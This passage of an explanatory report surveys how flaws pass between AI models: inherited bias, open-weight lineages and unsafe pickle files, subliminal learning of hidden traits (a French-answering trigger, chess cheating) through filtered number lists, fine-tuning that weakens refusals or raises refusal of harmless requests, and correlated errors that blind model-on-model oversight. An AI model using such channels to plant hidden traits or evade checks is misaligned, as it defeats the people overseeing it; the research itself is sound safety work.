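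Testing only whether fairness carried over would have missed this effect. The effect may be smaller in language models, because the experiment let the later developer change only the last layer, which kept the base model's learned visual features fixed. Full fine-tuning could change those features too. Hopkins and colleagues do not conclude that upstream developers should ignore fairness, since ignoring it also has consequences downstream.

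### Whether bias is unavoidable

Llama, Falcon and Mistral could develop similar biases without being derived from the same foundation model. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) argues that harmful bias follows from the training objective that all such models share. Developers train these models to match human writing as closely as possible, and that writing reflects people's prejudices as well as their knowledge.

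Resnik gives three statements about nurses. A nurse is a healthcare worker, which is part of the word's meaning. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to use in a guess. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which may be statistically true, but it would be wrong to assume from this that a woman at a party is a nurse. All three appear in text as patterns of words that tend to occur together. He argues that a model trained only to predict text has no basis for distinguishing acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones.

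Resnik argues that training on human feedback does not solve the problem of social bias. People disagree about what is harmful, and norms change. Developers also limit how far this training can move a model from its original state, because moving it too far would damage its useful abilities. Resnik cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

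One answer to Resnik is that developers can supply the distinction, so the model does not have to discover it. Arzaghi and colleagues decided that sex should not affect who a model predicts is likely to struggle with a loan, and trained the models accordingly. They also measured predictions about individuals, which is a better test for hidden bias than asking a model directly about women. However, they dealt only with bias between men and women. Developers would have to anticipate every other harmful association, and Resnik expects new problems to appear as they suppress old ones.

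Even if some bias is unavoidable, its size can vary. With three examples in the prompt, the larger Llama model had less than half the average bias of the smaller one, although both learned by predicting human text. Resnik acknowledges that his argument is not a proof, and that his conclusion might change if developers trained models on carefully selected text or gave them sources of knowledge other than text.

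When a critic asked for evidence that biased models harm people in practice, Resnik found it surprisingly hard to locate any systematic studies. The experiments on transfer don't provide that evidence, since they measure performance on test datasets, not outcomes for real applicants or borrowers. Resnik replied that regulators and companies don't usually wait for such proof, and that signs of harm in laboratory tests can be enough for them to delay or abandon a promising drug.

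## Open-weight models and the flaws their copies carry

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. They cannot correct a flaw for every user, as OpenAI and Microsoft could with ChatGPT and Copilot, because a later correction to the original does not change the copies people already have.

Developers build new models from many of those copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and found that models from the same family tended to resemble one another.

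### How a model acquires descendants

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model creates a derivative model:

derivative's parameters = original's parameters + changes from fine-tuning

If the original developer releases a corrected version of a model, a derivative of the old version still consists of the old parameters plus its maker's changes. To get the correction, the maker would have to fine-tune the corrected version, or add the old changes to it and check that they still work.

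A popular method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning cheaper. It leaves each large table of parameters, W₀, as it was and learns two thin tables, B and A, to add to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank, r, is the width of the thin tables, and α controls the size of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million parameters, but a rank-8 addition to it has only 65,536. Developers can share these additions, known as adapters, as small separate files.

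Developers also merge models, for example by averaging their parameters, and compress them, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Other people can then fine-tune the results. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning as a tree whose root is a pretrained model that hasn't been fine-tuned and in which every other model has exactly one parent. A merged model, however, has at least two parents, so it can inherit flaws from more than one family.

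Information about a model's origins can get lost as people adapt the model and share new versions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that model cards, the descriptions that accompany shared models, were shorter and relied more on templates for derivatives than for their parent models. Someone who downloads a model several generations removed from the original may not know which original to check for corrections.

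### Few ancestors behind many models

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face. The 2,008 applications that listed their models used 2,975 models between them, with little sign that use was concentrated in a few. Of these models, 2,059 appeared in only one application each, and even FLUX.1-dev, a popular image generator, appeared in only 64.

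The researchers then followed the fine-tuning links on each model's page, back to its ancestors and forward to its descendants. They found 109,211 models, of which 98,436 (90%) descended from 161 base models. One family was 40 generations deep.

Counting only the models that applications use directly can hide concentration, because many of those models may descend from the same original. Suppose 100 applications each use a different model. A regulator who counted direct use would conclude that no model had more than 1% of the market. But if 90 of those models descended from one original, a flaw in the original could reach 90 applications.

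The study does not show that real applications are this concentrated, because the 90% is a share of models, and the applications in the sample directly used fewer than 3% of the models traced. Of the models they used, 42.8% had a parent on record and about 1,700 did not. The search method also favours big families, because one popular model brings in all its descendants.

Other limitations in the data could hide concentration. The researchers relied on what uploaders disclosed, and almost half of the applications did not list a model. The sample also includes image and speech models, and applications on Hugging Face may differ from commercial products.

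### What can pass from a model to its copies

Ancestry matters for harm only if flaws survive copying and alteration.

| What may pass down | Where the flaw is | What could remove it from a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe file | In the file format, or in code stored with the parameters | Saving the parameters in a safer format, or removing the code |
| Learned behaviour | In the parameters | Further training that changes the behaviour |
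| Weakened safeguards | In the parameters, after training that made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests | New safety training, or another repair, followed by tests |

A derivative can lose one of these flaws and keep another. For example, saving a model in a safer format does not remove the social bias it learned in pretraining. Weakened safeguards often originate in a derivative, when fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's safety training, and models built from that derivative can inherit the weakness.

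### Models that security scanners flagged

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that appeared in a security company's database of unsafe models in January 2026. Many of the database's flags concerned pickle, a file format that can hold instructions as well as data. Opening a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code on the user's computer before the model produces any output. Other flags concerned hidden changes to a model's structure, or unsafe operations that start when the model runs.

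The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each flagged model and checked whether the matching projects also produced software packages. They used Hugging Face's records to find derivative models and applications hosted on the site.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
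| Parents of derivative models | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Flagged models had spread much further through code than through derivative models, since fewer than 1% had any recorded derivative. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 were also flagged.

One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications and had 24 derivatives. Only four of the 24 used SafeTensors, a safer format that stores parameters without executable code. The others kept the older format, and scanners had not checked most of the 24.

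A flag or a reference does not prove danger. The flagged model with the most references (976) is a test file made by Hugging Face that programmers mainly use in automated checks of their software. A program can also mention a model without loading it.

Nguyen and colleagues examined how programs handled 289 of the flagged models. They found 554 places where a program loaded a model in a way that could trigger the flaw. In 553 of them, the loading function had no suitable protection or the programmer had not turned it on. None of the recurring code patterns they identified checked where a model came from or whether someone had tampered with it. These findings make the risk credible, but whether an attack would succeed depends on the particular file and how the program runs. The study measured exposure and did not count attacks or victims.

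Hugging Face advises developers to specify the exact version of a model they want. This protects an application if someone later replaces the file with a malicious one. But if the specified version is faulty, the application will keep loading it even after the original developer releases a fix.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model derived from an open-weight model inherits its parent's behaviour at the start because it begins with the same parameters. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that behaviour can also pass from one model to another through generated data that seems unrelated to that behaviour, which they called subliminal learning.

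Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, so someone who inspected the training data would see no mention of cats. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

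In these experiments, teacher and student usually start as copies of the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise a theory of why this matters. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared original by a small change, d. Let J describe how each parameter affects the model's output on the number lists. The teacher's output then differs from the original's by about Jd. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd, and

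d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The step therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. A student trained to match the teacher's numbers may also acquire the teacher's animal preferences. A student that started from a different model would have a different J, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

More consequential traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teachers' number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none of the others. A tester who never tried a woman's name would miss the behaviour. In another experiment, three students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average,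 compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens, which carry more information than finished text. When the researchers used ordinary text for the French experiment, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the highest rate was 17%. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that this transfer can occur, but say they have not established how much it matters in commercial training.

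### Whether teacher and student need a common ancestor

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues had a similar result when they trained students on answers to unrelated questions from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. A Qwen student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, but a Nemotron student scored only 9.5%, about the same as one trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. If transfer always needed a common ancestor, subliminal learning would be a danger only between models of the same family.

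Tang and colleagues found that models pass on preferences more easily when they share a common ancestor, but can also do so without one. They taught animal preferences to small Pythia models and compared each student model with controls that had learned from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
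| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of pretraining data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some unrelated pairs did much better than the median, and the largest increase was 61.1 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of number lists, sharing the teacher's model gave them no consistent advantage. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that students with a different starting point acquired a trait just as well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer through unrelated data relies on features specific to each model, which would explain why it is usually weaker between model families.

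Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of LoRA settings. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same standard opening instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters instead of an adapter.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, argue that the earlier study had not adjusted the speed of training properly for each rank. When they corrected this, a student with a rank-1 adapter chose cats 87% of the time, while one with all its parameters trained on the same 25,800 lists chose them 3% of the time. Full training could also transmit a preference, but it needed far more data. The adapter strengthened the transfer here even though it limits how much a model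 can change. Both percentages come from the training speed that produced the strongest preference in each case, so 87% should not be read as a typical rate.

None of these experiments traced a harm in a real product to subliminal learning. If a derivative model shares a flaw with its parent, copied parameters are the simpler explanation. Subliminal learning matters more when a developer trains one model on another's output and relies on filtering to remove unwanted traits.

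### Safeguards after fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this training even if nobody intends it to. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compares related models from two small families, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with the original chat models. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Family | Safety: original | Safety: average of related models | Acceptance of harmless requests: original | Acceptance of harmless requests: average of related models |
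|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8 related models) | 55.8 | 50.9 | 27.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen (4 related models) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 46.4 | 26.3 |

Average safety fell by 4.9 points in the Llama family. It did not fall in the Qwen family, but the Qwen derivatives became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Two models account for most of the Llama decline, with falls of 17.5 and 14.2 points. The one with the 17.5-point fall is the pretrained model from which Meta made the chat model, so it never had the chat model's safeguards. Without it, the average fall is 3.1 points. Another derivative became 6.2 points safer.

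These figures don't measure how often safeguards weaken across Hugging Face, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models instead of taking a random sample and included some deliberately unsafe versions. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items, so small differences are uncertain. In tests of larger models, with four derivatives in each family, average safety rose by 1.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and fell by 2.3 points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

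Common ancestry can also make flaws easier to fix. Han and Takahashi extracted a safety correction from each original chat model and applied it to the related models without retraining them. In the small Llama family, this raised average safety by 8.5 points, though the models accepted slightly fewer harmless requests and three of the eight got worse overall. Whoever runs a copy still has to install the correction.

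### A mechanism shared by different types of harm

A modified copy with weaker safeguards may produce several types of harmful answer, because the ability to produce them seems to depend on a shared mechanism inside the model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied this mainly in three Llama and Qwen chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disabled parameters that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks.

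Disabling 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters (about 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest of the three models) greatly reduced harmful answers, even under attacks designed to get around refusals. Parameters identified from one type of harm also affected others. For example, disabling those linked to malicious software reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The parameters linked to harm barely overlapped with those that mattered for answering trivia questions.

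The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. Refusing such a request and carrying it out appear to depend on largely different parameters. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse while leaving much of its harmful ability in place. This would help explain why several types of harm might reappear together when refusals weaken. Han and Takahashi's average safety scores cannot show whether harms reappear together, because they combine different types of harm.

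Llama and Qwen come from different developers, so their similarity probably does not come from a shared parent model. Harmful and ordinary abilities were more clearly separated in models that had been through safety training, which makes similar training a better explanation. Orgad and colleagues do not present their method as a finished defence. The altered models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless financial questions, and further training could restore much of the harmful ability.

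## Models from different developers that make the same mistakes

Two models with no known parent model in common can still give the same wrong answer. This matters most when people use one model to check another. If both make the same mistake, the check misses it, and the models' agreement makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Two models have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same items more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Measuring this correlation requires an assumption, called a null model, about how often independent models would agree. Researchers disagree about which null model to use, and the choice can make most of the measured correlation disappear.

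### How often models pick the same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The answers came from two leaderboards, one on Hugging Face and the other Stanford University's HELM. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers.

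| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both err | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The rates expected by chance differ because each HELM question has three wrong options, while most Hugging Face questions have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

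Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. The architecture result may partly reflect the fact that many models on that site were derived from a few original models.

Estimated agreement was also 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on HELM when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points on HELM. The best models from rival companies may therefore share more mistakes than a strong and a weak model from the same company do.

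Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. By comparison, two Meta models, one built on the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the Google and Writer models, but a shared, undisclosed base model seems more likely than two companies independently producing nearly identical mistakes. If other pairs also have undisclosed links, the averages reflect some inheritance as well as convergence.

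### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, counted all agreement, right or wrong, and subtracted what accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both will be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so they should agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 64%, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

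The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar to each other, even after the adjustment.

Similarity between models also distorted the results when one model graded another's answers. Nine models judged free-text answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a large Llama model was right 67% of the time, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Kim and colleagues found a related problem on HELM, where a judging model overrated models less accurate than itself because it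 accepted wrong answers that it had also given.

### What a vote among models adds

If models made unrelated mistakes, people could correct many of them by asking several models and taking the most common answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, using 305 multiple-choice questions and 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 60% on HELM comes from pairs of models, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

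The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was often a different one.

The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and their combined vote beat 11 of them. Voting would therefore help someone who did not know which model was best, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. But 15 independent models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions. Shared mistakes removed more than half of that potential gain.

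Models of similar ability agreed most often. Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer. But some of the shared failures came from the test. All 15 models missed the same five questions. One depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, and two others probably misled the models because the correct answer was an option like "both" or "none".

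*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss from correlation as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

In a panel of nine AI judges, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

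### How often both models are wrong

With only two models, the chance of a shared error depends on how often each is wrong and how strongly their errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

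Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%.

| Correlation, ρ | Both wrong | Share of the better model's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 100% |

The two models can be wrong at the same time in at most 5% of cases, because the better model is wrong no more often than that, so the correlation between their errors cannot exceed 0.69 in this example. Even at a correlation of 0.3, checking against the weaker model would not reveal about half of the better model's errors.

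Gorbett and colleagues used the formula to examine whether it helps to choose models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. For this comparison, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a true-or-false judgment from each model's internal activity instead of using its written answers.

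| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but they shared about as many errors. The formula shows that this can happen when the model from the other family is slightly worse. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. They both accept 9.8% of false claims if ρ is 0.36, and 8.2% if ρ is 0.26. But if the model from the other family accepts 25% of false claims, they both accept 9.5% with ρ still at 0.26.

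In the study, two of the five families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. When the researchers kept only the three families with several models, the difference in accuracy between mixed and same-family pairs nearly disappeared. In that comparison, mixing families reduced shared errors by 0.9 points with one type of probe and not at all with the other. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

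Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Both claims cannot be true, so two models that accept both must share at least one mistake. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

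### The dispute over independence

Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that results like those of Kim and Goel depend heavily on the null model. They object that the earlier null models account for how accurate each language model is, but not for how hard each question is. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, which each of two language models misses 10% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which each misses half the time. Each model misses 300 questions in all. A null model based only on these totals predicts that both will miss 90 of the same questions (0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000). But if the two models' errors are independent on every question, they will still both miss about 5 easy questions and 125 hard ones, or 130 in total. The 40 extra joint failures come entirely from differences in difficulty.

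In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues reanalysed HELM and a larger set of models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They used item response theory, a method from the design of school and psychological tests:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier items, a measures how well an item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers applied the formula to each answer option separately, so it could also account for wrong options that models are especially likely to choose. When they assumed every item was equally difficult, the models' errors looked strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

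This seems to show that the models are mostly independent, but the second experiment gives a reason to doubt that. Nobody knows how difficult a question really is, so the method estimates its difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models in a sample get a question wrong because they share a weakness, the method will treat the question as hard and find no excess agreement.

Jo and colleagues first applied the method only to OpenAI's models on HELM. These models probably share much of their design and training, yet their errors looked almost uncorrelated. The estimated correlation among them rose as the researchers added models from other companies, because the added models could answer some of the questions that had seemed hard for every model. The same thing happened with 57 simpler programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests,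 which combine many decision trees, and their errors seemed independent until the sample included other types of program.

The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent. A null model can therefore show whether models agree more than a stated list of factors would predict, but it cannot prove that they are independent or identify the cause of any excess agreement.

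Jo and colleagues leave open whether the models in HELM show excess correlation, because those models may be too alike for researchers to tell what they share. On Hugging Face, they found two groups of models that matched developer and model family better than the subjects the models were good at, and they conclude that some excess correlation exists there. This conclusion rests on the judgment that a common origin is part of what researchers want to measure, and not something a null model should account for.

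Goel and colleagues had found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, but they were testing whether difficulty explained why better models resemble each other more. Jo and colleagues asked how much of the overall correlation difficulty explains, so both results can be true.

Whether to adjust for question difficulty depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know if companies' methods have made their models alike should adjust for it, because unrelated models would also get hard questions wrong. A hospital that uses one model to check another should not, because the check fails whenever both models make the same mistake, even if the question was hard.

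The way errors are calculated can also produce a high correlation, regardless of how difficult the questions are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as effectively one source. But each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome was the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters independently choose numbers at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen half the time. The correlation between their errors would still be 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models make similar forecasts.

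### Similar answers in open-ended writing

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead studied requests with many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They tested more than 70 models on 100 requests that resembled what people ask chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail.

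A program compared the answers by turning each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity score between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, where a score near 1 means that two texts are very close. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. In a chart of the metaphors about time, the answers formed two prominent groups, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

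In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time example with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and reanalysed 2,150 of the original study's answers. They used another model to label what each answer compared time to.

| Comparison | New answers | Answers from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
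| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers offered several metaphors. The labels show one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, so they do not support the description of two main groups. Schaeffer and colleagues still accept that the answers are concentrated. But they found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers about time exaggerate how alike the models are in general.

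Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their null model. Such answers score about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they at least share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

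Some excess similarity remained under the stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. However, both answers in each of Jiang and colleagues' pairs came from the same model, so the result is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that rival companies' models have converged.

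Neither study compares the models' answers with people's. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and they might do so as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them.

The wording of a request also affects how similar the answers are. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety more than tripled. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance, so the instruction may have varied the language of the answers more than their ideas.

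Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, provide a stricter comparison and some human data. They asked 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, a model saw 30 papers drawn at random from a pool of 120 and could cite at most ten. The papers had their real titles and abstracts but false authors and dates, and no citation counts, so the models could not simply favour famous work.

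The 12 most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% they would have received if the models had chosen at random. The models largely favoured the same papers, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Even with the best mixture of models, 55% of the excess concentration remained.

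Eight experts made the same kind of choice for 53 of the pieces. Their 12 most chosen papers received 18.9% of the selections, compared with 18.7% for random choice on the same 53 pieces. One expert made most of these choices, so they give only limited evidence of how researchers choose. Still, the results are better evidence of convergence than the time metaphors, because the random baseline used the same lists of papers. If many researchers rely on these models, the same papers could repeatedly go uncited, even though choosing one real paper over another is not an error.

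### Why models might converge

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. If a misconception is common on the web, many models could learn it separately, just as the image classifiers mentioned earlier all learned to associate grass with cows. Spiro found that human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release were already too high or too low in much the same subject areas as the models' forecasts. This is consistent with the models having absorbed human biases, though the comparison covers only five subject areas. Shared text alone does not explain why better models agree more, unless they learn that text more thoroughly.

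The clearest evidence would be a false statement that researchers could trace from particular web pages into several companies' models. Such tracing is difficult because companies keep most of their training data private. Kim et al., Goel et al. and Manrique et al. all inferred similarity from the models' answers.

Models may also learn from one another. Developers often train one model on another's output, and AI-written text on the web can enter training data unintentionally. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the similar phrasing they found. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers so that this kind of training within one company would not distort their results, but a company can also train on a rival's output. A model trained this way should copy mistakes specific to the model it learned from, including ones that are rare on the web. Looking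 for such mistakes would help separate this cause from the effect of shared training text.

Similar training methods are a third possible explanation for shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity of errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They also studied Mamba models, which use an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

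Training could also give models similar habits when they guess. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern across 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letter when Ali reordered the options. But the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it. Another test counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every order, which removed the part of the pattern that affected guesses. The marginal excess left in that test seemed to come from Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of near-duplicate models, which shows how a few unusual models can make a result look general.

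The questions may explain much of this agreement. The expected agreement of 33% on HELM is calculated as if all three wrong options were equally attractive. If one option instead attracted 75% of the wrong answers and the other two attracted 12.5% each, two independent models would choose the same option 59% of the time if both were wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). This is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed.

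This calculation does not rule out a common cause in training, because a wrong option may attract only models that learned the same misconception. Researchers could test this by giving the questions to people who don't know the answers. If those people chose the same wrong options as the models, the wording would be enough to explain the shared mistakes; otherwise, a cause in training would be more likely.

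Mistakes in the answer key could help explain why the best models agree most. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 20 with the wrong answer marked as correct. Two good models may both give the true answer to those 20, and the test will record 20 shared errors. Those 20 make up half the errors of a model that misses 40 questions, but only a small part of the errors of one that misses 300. The Colombian test had at least one faulty question, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the 15 models gave the marked answer. Gorbett and colleagues doubt that bad labels explain their own results, since the probes' errors were strongly correlated even on their cleanest dataset. Experts could check for this problem in the leaderboards by reviewing the questions that the best models miss in common.

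## Job applicants rejected by every employer that uses similar screening

When several employers screen applicants with similar models, they may wrongly reject the same people. Suppose ten employers consider the same 100 applicants and each wrongly rejects ten, for a total of 100 wrongful rejections. If these are spread evenly, every applicant loses one opportunity. If all ten employers reject the same ten people, those ten lose every opportunity and the other 90 lose none.

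Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which particular people or groups get negative outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by comparing how often people fail everywhere with how often they would if the failures were independent:

homogenization = observed share who fail everywhere ÷ (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × …)

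If three employers each reject half of all applicants and decide independently, 12.5% of applicants would be rejected by all three. If 25% are actually rejected by all three, the score is 2, because the actual rate is twice the expected one.

The score does not measure how many people are harmed. Three identical systems score 10,000 if each fails 1% of people, but only 4 if each fails half. The formula also does not account for differences in applicants' qualifications, which can raise the score just as differences in question difficulty make unrelated models look alike.

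### Applicants who get no interview

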